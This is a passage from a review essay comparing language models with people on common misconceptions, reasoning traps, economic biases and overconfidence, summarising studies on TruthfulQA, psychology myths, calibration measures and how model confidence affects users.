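They also showed how training on the benchmark can go wrong. They had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers, with negations and hedges in the false answers and plain assertions in the true ones. A classifier built on a small Llama model and trained on the full TruthfulQA was right about only 27% of these pairs, well below the 50% expected from guessing. It had learned how true answers to myth questions tend to be worded. After training on the cleaned version, it reached 45%. An assistant might learn the same pattern, but the experiment doesn't show that any has.

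For these reasons, it is hard to say how well current models score. The highest score on a public leaderboard in May 2026 was 66.9%, for a small model called Granite 3.3 8B Instruct. This does not show that models have got worse since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because developers use different versions of the test and a leaderboard contains only the models that somebody has entered. Scores can also be badly wrong. In *TriEval* (2026), Claude Haiku got 0% on 30 TruthfulQA questions because it wrote explanations where the scoring program accepted only a single letter. The other three models scored between 40% and 83%.

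### Fifty psychology myths

*Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (Koopman and Zuccon, 2025) compares models with people more directly. Four models had to answer "True" or "False" to 50 statements from a well-known book of psychological myths, and then explain each answer. The myths included that we use only 10% of our brains, that handwriting reveals personality, and that the polygraph accurately detects dishonesty.

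With a neutral prompt, the models accepted between 8% and 24% of the myths, compared with 63% and 51% in the two human results. Koopman and Zuccon also had a language model write passages arguing for and against each myth, and gave those passages to the models along with the question.

| Model | Neutral prompt | With a passage against the myth | With a passage for the myth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8% | 0% | 51% |
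| Llama 4 | 8% | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22% | 0% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 24% | 8% | 41% |

The human results come from Meinz and colleagues' 2024 study of 150 psychology students. Education made little difference in the earlier research that Koopman and Zuccon review, although psychology students might be expected to do better than the general public. In that research, Furnham and Hughes questioned 829 people, who believed 43% of the myths. Human figures for the same list therefore range from 43% to 63%, well above the highest figure for any model, 24%.

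Part of this gap may come from the test, because all 50 statements are scored as false. A model that answered "False" to everything would get a perfect score without knowing any psychology, while a person who tends to agree with plausible statements would do badly. Hughes, Lyddy and Kaplan gave four versions of a forty-item misconception test to 404 undergraduates and found that question phrasing and answer format both strongly influenced how many misconceptions the students endorsed. Adding an equal number of true statements would show how much of the models' advantage comes from knowledge and how much from a tendency to answer "False".

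Some of the statements are also more defensible than others. The claim that our eyes emit light that makes us see is plainly false, but a model could have respectable reasons for accepting that psychiatric labels stigmatize people or that intelligence tests are biased against certain groups. Accepting twelve such statements would be enough to produce GPT-4o's 24%.

### Arguing both sides

The models generally accepted more myths when Koopman and Zuccon put "I truly believe" before the myth than when they used the neutral prompt, and generally accepted fewer with "I'm very sceptical of". The models may have been deferring to the user, but the wording is ambiguous. They were told to judge whether the statement was true, and "I truly believe that we use 10% of our brains" is true if the speaker believes it. A clearer test would have the user mention the belief first and then ask separately whether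 the myth is true.

The written passages had a larger effect. A supporting passage raised the share of myths that Llama 3.3 accepted from 22% to 65%, slightly more than the students accepted. With an opposing passage, it accepted none. Koopman and Zuccon conclude that the models contain both points of view, whereas a person typically holds only one.

People can argue both sides too. A barrister who believes in the polygraph can write a good speech against it, but he will still believe in it afterwards and will probably say so to a friend, a pollster or a colleague. We attribute the belief to him because it explains what he says in all these situations. With a model, the prompt affects whether the answer resembles those of the believers or the sceptics in its training text. For example, GPT-3's truthfulness on TruthfulQA fell to 12.5% when the prompt contained sample answers from a conspiracy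 theorist.

Figures like 8% or 24% therefore depend on both the model and the prompt. People's answers also depend on the wording, and a well-written passage might persuade many of the students. Koopman and Zuccon did not give the passages to people, so we don't know how much of the difference is peculiar to models. Models also vary in how easily they are swayed. Llama 4 accepted only 4% of the myths after reading passages that supported them, and most people would probably be much easier to sway.

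Passages from the web had a milder effect. Koopman and Zuccon retrieved one passage for each myth from a general collection of web pages. These passages generally reduced the models' acceptance of the myths. Llama 4's acceptance rate fell from 8% to zero, but Gemini's rose from 8% to 10%. The models' answers also depended less on the user's stated attitude when they had a passage. Since many assistants now search the web, whether they repeat a myth may depend partly on which page they find.

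### Reasoning mistakes that disappeared

People make systematic mistakes in reasoning as well as in matters of fact. The cognitive reflection test contains problems with a tempting wrong answer. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) gives a version in which a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The camera costs $0.20, but many people subtract $1 from $1.40 and answer $0.40, which would make the potato $1.40 and the pair $1.80.

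Hagendorff and colleagues gave 150 problems of this sort to OpenAI's models and compared the models' answers with those of 455 people recruited online. They sorted the answers into correct answers, the tempting mistake, and other mistakes. We can also calculate from their figures how often an error was the tempting one.

| | Correct | Tempting mistake | Other mistakes | Tempting share of all mistakes |
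|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% | 7% | 89% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 5% | 80% | 15% | 84% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

Smaller and older models mostly gave answers that made little sense, such as "a lot". Larger models could interpret the problems well enough to give the tempting wrong answer, and GPT-3-davinci-003 gave it more often than people did. ChatGPT-3.5 was wrong 41% of the time, less often than people, and most of its errors were ones that people seldom make.

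Part of the change came from the models writing out their working. When Hagendorff and colleagues told GPT-3-davinci-003 to use algebra, the tempting mistake fell from 80% of answers to 29%. But correct answers rose only to 28%, and other mistakes rose to 43%, because the model often set up the algebra badly. When they told ChatGPT-4 not to explain its reasoning, the tempting mistake returned in 10% of answers, though the model still solved 88% of the problems.

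*(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2024) also found that models' failures on psychological tasks often did not match familiar human biases.

### Beliefs and preferences

Economists have since compared models' errors with human errors on a wider range of questions. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put 16 classic questions to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, and classified each answer as rational, human-like or neither. They counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational and matched the most common human response in earlier research.

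Ten of the questions concerned beliefs. One tested for the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is due after a run of heads. The other six concerned preferences. In one of these, you receive $1,000 and choose between a certain $500 more and an even chance of $1,000 more. Then you imagine receiving $2,000 instead, and choose between a certain loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000. In both cases, you can end up with $1,500 for certain or take an even chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000, but most people take the certain amount in the first case and gamble in the second.

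Newer and larger models gave more rational answers to questions about beliefs but more human-like answers to questions about preferences. Google's older Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two of the ten belief questions, the small Gemini 1.5 Flash to five, and the large Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one of the six preference questions, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. One exception was the largest Llama model, which answered the $1,000 question rationally every time, while the largest models from the other three companies gave the human-like answer every time.

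Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes a model's preferences more human, while more data and computing power help it find the right answer when there is one. Shapira and colleagues found that assistants predict people's choices between lotteries better than base models do, which fits the first conjecture. Questions about beliefs matter more for studying confident errors than questions about preferences, because someone who dislikes gambling with gains but not with losses may be inconsistent but has not said anything false about the world.

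Answers that count as human-like can still differ from those of a group of people. Bini and colleagues asked each model each question 100 times. In 52 of the 64 combinations of a question and one of the four largest models, all 100 answers fell into the same category. A hundred people would rarely all agree, since "the human response" to these questions is only the most common answer people gave. A model that gives it every time resembles the always-myth model, which makes the same mistake as people but more often than they do.

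Bini and colleagues also used a forecasting task. The computer generated a series by the rule

*x*ₜ = μ + ρ*x*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ,

where μ is a constant, εₜ is a random shock and ρ determines how much of the previous value carries over. If ρ is 0, the last value is no help in predicting the next one. People tend to forecast as if ρ were higher than it is, so they expect a high value to be followed by another high value too often. The smaller models made the same mistake, while the larger ones forecast the next value about as well as the rule allows.

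The larger models still showed the bias when they had to forecast five steps ahead, overestimating how long a high value would last, as people do. In the original experiment, telling people more about the rule made no difference to their forecasts, but telling the larger models more made their forecasts worse, so that even their predictions of the next value became biased. This difference suggests that the bias does not have quite the same cause in people and models, though it may look the same.

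Instructions meant to reduce a model's biases can have little effect or even backfire. Bini and colleagues found that telling models to act as a rational investor raised the share of rational answers by only about 3 to 4 percentage points. When they added a summary of the best-known human errors in choosing between gambles and told the models to avoid them, the share of rational answers on the three questions about such gambles fell by about 29 percentage points. Describing the errors seems to have made the models more likely to commit them.

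### Questions the model has seen before

Many of these questions are famous, and the training text contains discussions of them that include the answers. Researchers call this contamination. A model that gives the right answer may be recalling it. Bini and colleagues used the psychologists' original questions, and newer models have had more text to learn the answers from. Meta trained Llama 2 on about 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion.

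Whether a model is recalling an answer matters less for myths than for reasoning problems. A person who learned from a book about common myths that we use more than 10% of our brains knows that fact, and for most purposes so does a model that learned it from the same book. But memorizing that the camera costs $0.20 doesn't show that a person or a model can work out the price.

Recall might also explain why beliefs and preferences diverged. Writers who discuss the gambler's fallacy explain which answer is right, while those who discuss the $1,000 question usually report what most people chose, since neither choice is a mistake on its own. A model that had learned from both discussions would give the correct answer about coins and the popular answer about money, and would do so more reliably if it had more training text. This is speculation, but Bini and colleagues would need new questions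 to rule it out.

Their forecasting task is some evidence against it, because they generated new series and the larger models still did better. Hagendorff and colleagues had the same worry, so they wrote new problems about potatoes and cameras instead of using the well-known bat-and-ball problem.

Changing the objects and numbers in a problem makes it impossible for a model to recall the answer, but the model may still use a shortcut it has learned for that type of problem. Hagendorff and colleagues showed GPT-3-davinci-003 some solved examples before asking a new question. In one type of problem, 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the model has to say how long 4 people would take to tailor 4. Accuracy on this type rose from 2% to 92% after two examples, but a model can answer correctly without understanding the problem, because the answer is always the length of time given in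 the question. The camera problems needed about 30 examples to reach 78%. A later model trained on many such problems could have learned the same shortcuts.

One way to detect whether a model has memorized the solution to a trick question is to remove the trick. For example, if a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together and the potato costs $1, rather than $1 more than the camera, then the camera costs $0.40, and nearly everybody would say so. A model that applied the memorized solution would answer $0.20, a mistake few people would make, even though it would have looked more rational than people on the original puzzle.

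Models have less of an advantage over people on unfamiliar problems. On Studdiford and Lupyan's everyday problems, such as the one about soup and a stove, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 outscored people by only 16 to 19 points, whereas ChatGPT-4 outscored people by 58 points on the cognitive reflection problems. The two sets of problems also differ in other ways, so contamination is only one possible reason for the difference.

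Researchers test models on famous myths, which are probably the ones refuted most often in the training text. Models may be much more likely to endorse an equally common false belief that nobody has bothered to refute, perhaps one about how a household appliance works. Tests that use famous myths therefore probably exaggerate how much less likely models are than people to endorse false beliefs.

### Rate and pattern

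The evidence suggests fairly clearly that recent assistants accept common misconceptions and fall for classic reasoning traps less often than people do, unless the prompt pushes them towards the error. The size of the difference is uncertain. The comparisons used one person with internet access, some psychology students and a group of online recruits, none of which is a sample of the public. The questions were also mostly well known, and the format may have favoured the models. Still, a gap between 24% and 51% is large enough that better methods would probably not remove it altogether.

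The pattern is less clear for reasoning mistakes and misconceptions. In reasoning, the older GPT-3 models made the characteristic human mistake, while ChatGPT-3.5 and ChatGPT-4 largely stopped making it but still made some errors of their own. For myths, we can't tell from a total such as 8% whether a model accepts the same ones that people do. There is a consistent human pattern to compare models with. Bensley and Lilienfeld (2015) gave a test of psychological misconceptions to two groups of students (162 and 173), and the frequencies of answers to each item were highly consistent between the groups.

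Even a model with few errors could be tested against such a pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 each accepted four of the 50 myths. Suppose that a survey identifies the ten myths that people accept most often. If a model's four were a random selection, fewer than one of them would fall among those ten on average, and the chance that all four would is

C(10, 4) / C(50, 4) = 210 / 230,300,

or about one in 1,100, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. Four answers could therefore be enough to show that a model's remaining misconceptions are the popular ones. The researcher would first have to remove the debatable statements, because a model and a person who both think that psychiatric labels cause stigma may simply both have a point. If the four turned out to be myths that hardly anybody believes, the model would be less gullible than people overall but would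 have misconceptions of its own.

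## Overconfidence

A model that accepts only 8% of popular myths could still be completely sure of each one it accepts. A good stand-in for a person would be wrong as often as the person and equally sure when wrong. Studies disagree about whether models meet this standard. Some have found models far more overconfident than equally accurate people, while others have found them slightly better than people at judging their own performance. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions, the way researchers ask about confidence, and the age of the models.

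### Measuring overconfidence

For a whole set of answers, researchers calculate overconfidence as follows:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy.

Suppose that somebody answers 20 questions and says after each one how sure they are.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 3 | 60% | −10 points |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% | +10 points |
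| 100% | 10 | 8 | 80% | +20 points |

Their mean confidence is (5 × 50 + 5 × 70 + 10 × 100) / 20, or 80%, and they got 14 of the 20 right, or 70%. They are therefore overconfident by 10 percentage points. But this figure hides some of their misjudgement, because the underconfidence in the first row cancels part of the overconfidence in the other two. The expected calibration error (ECE) avoids this by ignoring the sign of each gap and weighting its size by the number of answers:

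ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Here it comes to 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 20, or 15 points. Researchers usually group the answers into ten or so equal ranges of confidence, and their choice of ranges can change the result.

Neither formula measures whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If the same person had said "70%" all 20 times, both measures would be zero, but nobody could have told from the confidence ratings which six answers were wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this property, sensitivity, from calibration. A common measure of sensitivity is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 when confidence gives no information about which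 answers are right, and 1 when every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one. For the answers in the table, it is 0.62.

### Stated percentages, internal probabilities and wording

A researcher can measure a model's confidence by asking it for a percentage, reading the probability it gave to its answer, or judging how certain its wording sounds. These methods can give different results for the same answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found that all the models tested on US medical exam questions stated confidence above 80% whether they were right or wrong. The probabilities they gave to their answers were also high, but were more likely to exceed 80% when the answer was right.

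In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than internal probabilities in GPT-4o and two Llama models. This is compatible with the other finding, which concerns sensitivity rather than calibration. Michael and colleagues also had the models reason in writing before they answered. Once a model has written that the answer should be C, it will give C a very high probability as the next word, even if its reasoning was shaky.

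The word "calibrated" can mislead. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* describes both experts and models as calibrated because they were right more often when they were more confident. That is evidence of sensitivity, meaning that confidence rises with accuracy, but someone whose confidence was always 30 points too high could pass the same test.

Confidence is harder to score when a model expresses it in words. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama models on multiple-choice questions in five languages and asked them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I am 100% sure" in their answers. About 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the larger Llama model and 49% for the smaller one. The Llama models were about equally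 accurate whether they sounded certain or doubtful.

The models also followed each language's conventions. In Japanese, where speakers hedge more, 59% of GPT-4o's phrases expressed weak certainty, while in Mandarin 80% expressed strong certainty. A model's tone therefore depends on how people usually write in a language and on post-training that rewards a confident tone, as well as on how likely its answer is to be right. Most comparisons between models and people use confidence stated as a percentage, because researchers can ask both for it in the same way.

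### People and models on the same questions

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated yes-or-no reasoning questions automatically to try to avoid ones the models had seen in training. They asked five models for an answer and for the probability that it was right. All five overestimated their accuracy, by amounts ranging from 20 percentage points for OpenAI's o1 to 60 for GPT-3.5. The models' average confidence was very similar, so the differences in overconfidence came mostly from large differences in accuracy.

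People recruited online each answered ten questions from a set of 2,000. They were right 66% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but thought they were right 70% of the time. They were overconfident by only 4 points, far less than any of the models. They also admitted to guessing, giving nearly 35% of their answers a 50:50 chance of being right.

When people said they were 100% sure, they were right 81% of the time, so they were overconfident by 19 points. The three most accurate models were overconfident by a similar amount, 14 to 20 points, when they were completely sure. As stated confidence fell, the models became more overconfident, while people became less so. When people said they were 50% sure, they were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident.

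Sun and colleagues describe this with a confidence gradient, the number of points by which accuracy falls when confidence falls by one point. If the gradient is *g*, then

change in overconfidence = (*g* − 1) × fall in confidence.

When people's confidence fell by 10 points, their accuracy fell by only about 5 (*g* ≈ 0.5), so they became about 5 points less overconfident. For GPT-4o and o1, *g* was about 2.5, so the same drop in confidence came with a 25-point drop in accuracy and made them about 15 points more overconfident. If such a model is right 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 100%, it will be right only about 55% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%.

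Sun and colleagues see this as an extreme case of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject also fail to see how little they know. A person who recognises a Roman emperor's name in a question may realise that she knows little Roman history. Sun and colleagues argue that a model has no information indicating that there were other Roman figures who never appeared in its training text. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it.

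Models tend to use only the top of the confidence scale, which may be part of the explanation. Sun and colleagues class a model's answer as low-confidence if its stated confidence is between 80% and 90%. If a model expresses all its doubts within 20 points, a small fall in confidence has to represent a large fall in accuracy. The percentages are then badly wrong but still informative, and a user who knew how accuracy changed with stated confidence could read 90% as something like 55%.

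### Hard questions and easy ones

Moore and Healy explained why people overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues tested for it in 11 models, using six sets of questions and a plan they had registered in advance. Overall, the models were 88% confident and 79% accurate, but the gap depended strongly on the questions.

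| Questions | GPT-4o: confidence | GPT-4o: accuracy | o3: confidence | o3: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school test | 86% | 36% | 82% | 97% |
| True-or-false trivia | 93% | 85% | 83% | 86% |
| School science | 92% | 97% | 83% | 98% |
| Reading comprehension | 79% | 93% | 76% | 98% |

GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 61 points across these sets, but its confidence varied by only 14. It was more confident on the logic puzzles, where it got most answers wrong, than on the reading questions, where it got nearly all of them right. The newer o3 was underconfident on all four sets.

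These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Michael and colleagues wrote a test called LifeEval that varies only the difficulty. A model learns the sex of an American and an age that this person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables supply the correct probability. For a guess *k* and a margin of *r* years, it is

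*P* = Σ *S*ᵢ*q*ᵢ, summed over the ages *i* from *k* − *r* to *k* + *r*,

where *S*ᵢ is the chance of living to age *i* and *q*ᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was only 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability 92.0%. Their confidence moved in the right direction but not far enough.

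Michael and colleagues attribute the hard-easy effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy. An invented example shows how noise alone can produce the effect. Half the questions in a quiz are hard, and a contestant gets 30% of them right. The other half are easy, and she gets 90% of them right. But a quarter of the hard questions look easy to her, and a quarter of the easy ones look hard. She therefore gets 45% right among the questions that look hard (0.75 × 30 + 0.25 × 90) and 75% right among those that look easy. If she states exactly these figures as her confidence, she will average 52.5% on the hard questions, which is too high, and 67.5% on the easy ones, which is too low.

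She is then perfectly calibrated, since she is right 45% of the time when she says 45% and 75% of the time when she says 75%. Yet her average confidence is 22.5 points too high on the hard questions (0.75 × 45% + 0.25 × 75% = 52.5%) and 22.5 points too low on the easy ones (67.5%).

The hard-easy effect is therefore weak evidence that people and models judge themselves by a similar process, because anyone with imperfect information about difficulty will tend to show it. But the contestant is not overconfident on average, so noise alone can't explain why the models were, by 9 points. Michael and colleagues think this came partly from using hard questions and partly from relevant facts that the models lacked, with no sign that anything was missing. Noise alone also can't explain why the models that Sun and colleagues tested were right far less than 90% of the time when their stated confidence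 was 90%.

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) found a related pattern in models' answers to multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weaker models were more overconfident than stronger ones, and models were more overconfident about rare languages such as COBOL and Prolog than about popular ones. The paper notes that psychologists still argue over whether the human version of this pattern has a cognitive cause or is merely statistical.

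Models' confidence may be even less sensitive to difficulty than people's. Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) found this in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, when they compared GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 with the people Moore and Healy had studied. The comparison is loose because the original questions were not available and the models answered different ones, but the models' insensitivity is clear. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for an answer and a confidence in the usual way, its calibration error was 3 points on high-school biology, where it was right 95% of the time, and 49 points on expert chemistry, where it was right 35% of the time.

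### Models that reason before answering

Models that developers market as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, were much better calibrated than ordinary chat models. On LifeEval, the five reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 53.5% and an average accuracy of 54.2%. The six chat models averaged 66.5% confidence and 52.8% accuracy. The correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. For Claude 3 Haiku, a chat model, overconfidence rose by almost exactly one point for every point by which the questions got harder, which is what happens when confidence doesn't respond to difficulty at all.

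The reasoning models may have memorized the life tables, which are public, but memorization cannot explain their whole advantage. Michael and colleagues used another model to check the written reasoning for specific figures from the tables. It found strong signs of them in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but in only one of 751 answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, another reasoning model, whose calibration error was just 4 points.

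Reasoning doesn't guarantee good calibration on other tasks. On the logic puzzles, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 81% confident and 42% accurate, little better than a chat model. DeepSeek-R1 was almost completely confident on the same puzzles and got 95% of them right. The benefit may come partly from solving more of the questions, which would justify high confidence even if the model were no better at judging its own answers.

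### Estimates before and after a task

People can learn from how a task went. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to estimate their scores before and after several tasks. One task was to say what 20 quick sketches depicted. Another was to answer 22 trivia questions that were hard to look up, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season.

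| Task | Who | Correct answers | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |

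Gemini recognised fewer than one sketch in 20 on average, but its estimate of its own score rose from 10 to more than 14. A person who failed to recognise nearly every drawing would presumably have noticed. Cash and colleagues suggest that people judge themselves partly by how a task feels, such as how easily an answer comes to mind, and that models have no such experience.

Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, reported that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations afterwards. The journal article's results are more mixed. Claude 3.5 Haiku's estimates got closer to its real scores in both studies that included it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did so on the trivia questions. People's estimates improved after the sketches but not after the trivia, when people became too pessimistic and expected fewer correct answers than the 11 they could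 have got by tossing a coin.

Cash and colleagues also found that models often estimated their own scores more accurately than people did. Across five studies, which included predictions of football games and Academy Awards, the models' estimates were closer to their real scores in 13 of 24 comparisons, people's were closer in seven, and there was no clear difference in four. Sonnet underestimated its score on the trivia questions both before and after answering them.

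### Which questions people and models are sure about

As with error rates, people and models can have similar average confidence overall without being confident on the same questions. Sun and colleagues compared the average confidence of people and models on each question and found a correlation of only 0.082. The models' confidence therefore accounted for less than 1% of the variation in people's confidence, and did almost nothing to predict which questions people would be unsure about.

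This weak correlation matters more for simulating people than the difference in average overconfidence. A researcher could correct the average by subtracting a fixed number of points from every answer, but the correlation would still be 0.082. Someone using a model to find health claims that people feel unsure about, for instance, might pick the wrong ones. The true correlation may be somewhat higher, because each person answered only ten of the 2,000 questions. The average for any one question may therefore come from only a few people, and that noise pulls correlations towards zero.

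The correlation between people's confidence and models' confidence also varies with the task. Cash and colleagues found a correlation of 0.88 between people and ChatGPT on the sketches. On questions about an unnamed university, such as whether the engineering school's courses got better ratings than the fine arts school's, the correlations between people and four models ranged from 0.46 to 0.71. On the trivia questions they ranged from 0.17 to 0.46, and only Sonnet's was statistically significant. This may be because a bad drawing is hard for anyone to recognise, whereas confidence about trivia depends on what a person has read or watched. Each task had only 20 to 30 items, so these correlations are imprecise.

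Adding more models is unlikely to help, because models tend to be confident about the same questions. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) asked 20 models whether they were confident about questions from six tests. On factual questions, a single shared factor accounted for most of the variation in their stated confidence. Differences in confidence between models did little or nothing to predict which would do better. Asking 20 models may therefore be more like asking one person 20 times than asking 20 different people.

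### Confidence in a role

A persona prompt changes a model's confidence but may not change its accuracy. Xu and colleagues asked three models to answer science questions as an expert, as a layman and as a randomly chosen person. The models gave higher estimates of their scores as experts and lower ones as laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. A model playing a layman may therefore sound like one without making the mistakes a layman would make.

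Some of the changes followed stereotypes. Llama 3 and Claude 3 Sonnet expressed less confidence when they answered as women than as men, again without much difference in accuracy. They also expressed less confidence when they answered as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people in between. GPT-4o's confidence was nearly the same for every group. A researcher who found a confidence gap between simulated men and women could therefore be measuring a stereotype in the model, and a different model might show no gap.

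### Why the studies disagree

How a researcher asks a model for its confidence can reverse the result. Xu and colleagues tried three ways of asking GPT-4o 100 short factual questions from the SimpleQA test.

| Request to GPT-4o | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer each question and state your confidence | 31% | 87% | +56 points |
| Answer ten questions, then estimate how many are right | 36% | 78% | +42 points |
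| Estimate how many of ten you could answer, without answering | 36% | 25% | −11 points |

Xu and colleagues suggest that producing an answer interferes with judging it, though they leave the mechanism open. The same model can look very overconfident or slightly underconfident on the same questions. Sun and colleagues asked for confidence in each answer, while Cash and colleagues based their main comparison on estimates of a total score. People's confidence also depends on which of these they are asked for, and in the football study they were slightly underconfident about their total scores.

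How well people's confidence tracks their accuracy also depends on the task. In the study by Sun and colleagues, people were right more often when they were more confident. On the trivia questions that Cash and colleagues used, people's confidence in single answers had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Three of the four models did better, although none did well. A claim that people are better or worse than models at judging their own answers therefore needs to specify the kind of question.

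The age of the models explains part of the remaining difference, since GPT-3.5 was the most overconfident model that Sun and colleagues tested and o1 the least. But progress has been uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions using the Brier score, which is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and says 25% each time scores 0.1875.

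Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, and Claude was underconfident on every type of question. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from the same generation, scored 0.367, worse than models from the previous generation. Within each family and generation, larger models did better than smaller ones. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with little reasoning, 0.117 with the standard amount and 0.121 with the most. As on TruthfulQA, the human score (0.105) comes from one person with internet access, who here had a minute for each question.

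### Models in the second half of 2026

The newest results cover much harder problems. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, and estimated that it had at least a 50% chance of settling each one. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated. The model's estimates for the other 87 averaged 61.7%, which implies that it would settle about 54. It settled nine, or 10.3%, so it was overconfident by 51 percentage points.

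The model settled nine of the 87 open conjectures, which is impressive, but it was overconfident. It settled only four of the 17 to which it gave at least a 75% chance. Khaitan and colleagues report that it often mistook a plausible first step for a nearly complete proof. Its estimates were still useful for choosing between problems (AUROC 0.714), and it settled a smaller share of the conjectures it rated below 75%, five of 70.

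The design probably exaggerated the overconfidence. If a model's estimates contain random errors, a list of problems that it rates above 50% will include many that it has rated too high and leave out those it has rated too low. This seems unlikely to account for all 51 points. No mathematicians made forecasts for the same conjectures, so the study can't show whether people would have been more realistic.

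On easier work, current models differ in how closely their confidence matches their accuracy. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked several models to read values from charts. GPT-5.6 Sol was 98% confident and 97% accurate, Claude Fable 5 was 89% confident and 97% accurate, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 98% confident and 84% accurate. In a second test, the models searched financial documents. GPT-5.6 Sol was right every time when the answer took two linked look-ups but only two-thirds of the time when it took five, even when its folder held only the relevant documents. Sánchez reports that the models' stated confidence was the same whether their answers were right or wrong. A model that looks well calibrated on simple charts may therefore be badly overconfident on harder questions.

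Further training may reduce models' overconfidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models mostly state confidence levels within a narrow range, which leaves reinforcement learning few alternatives to reward. Teaching the models to use a wider range before reinforcement learning improved calibration and sensitivity across 16 tests. If developers adopt such methods, models could become better calibrated than most people. That would improve their advice but make them less accurate stand-ins for overconfident respondents.

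### How a model's confidence affects its users

Sun and colleagues ran a second experiment to see what happens when people take a model's advice. Participants answered a question, stated their confidence, and then saw an answer from GPT-4o, o1 or Llama 3.1. Some also saw how confident the model was. They could then revise their answer and their confidence, while a control group revised theirs without help.

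The advice raised people's accuracy by between 5.6 and 7 percentage points, but it raised their confidence more. Their overconfidence, initially about 4 points, grew by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer. When they also saw the model's confidence, their overconfidence grew by 7.6 points, slightly more than their accuracy did, and they were not significantly more accurate than with the answer alone.

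Almost all of the change came from people who had been less sure of their own answers. When they saw both the model's answer and its confidence, their accuracy rose by 11.9 points and their overconfidence by 14.1 points. People who were already fairly sure hardly reacted. Model answers with more than 90% confidence made people more accurate. Answers with 80% to 90% confidence did not, but they still made people more overconfident. To a person, 85% confidence sounds like a strong recommendation, but for these models it indicated considerable uncertainty.

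People's confidence had a low correlation with the models', so when people were unsure of a question, the model was no more likely than usual to be unsure too, and its advice was of roughly average quality. If people and models had struggled with the same questions, the advice would have helped less where people most needed it.

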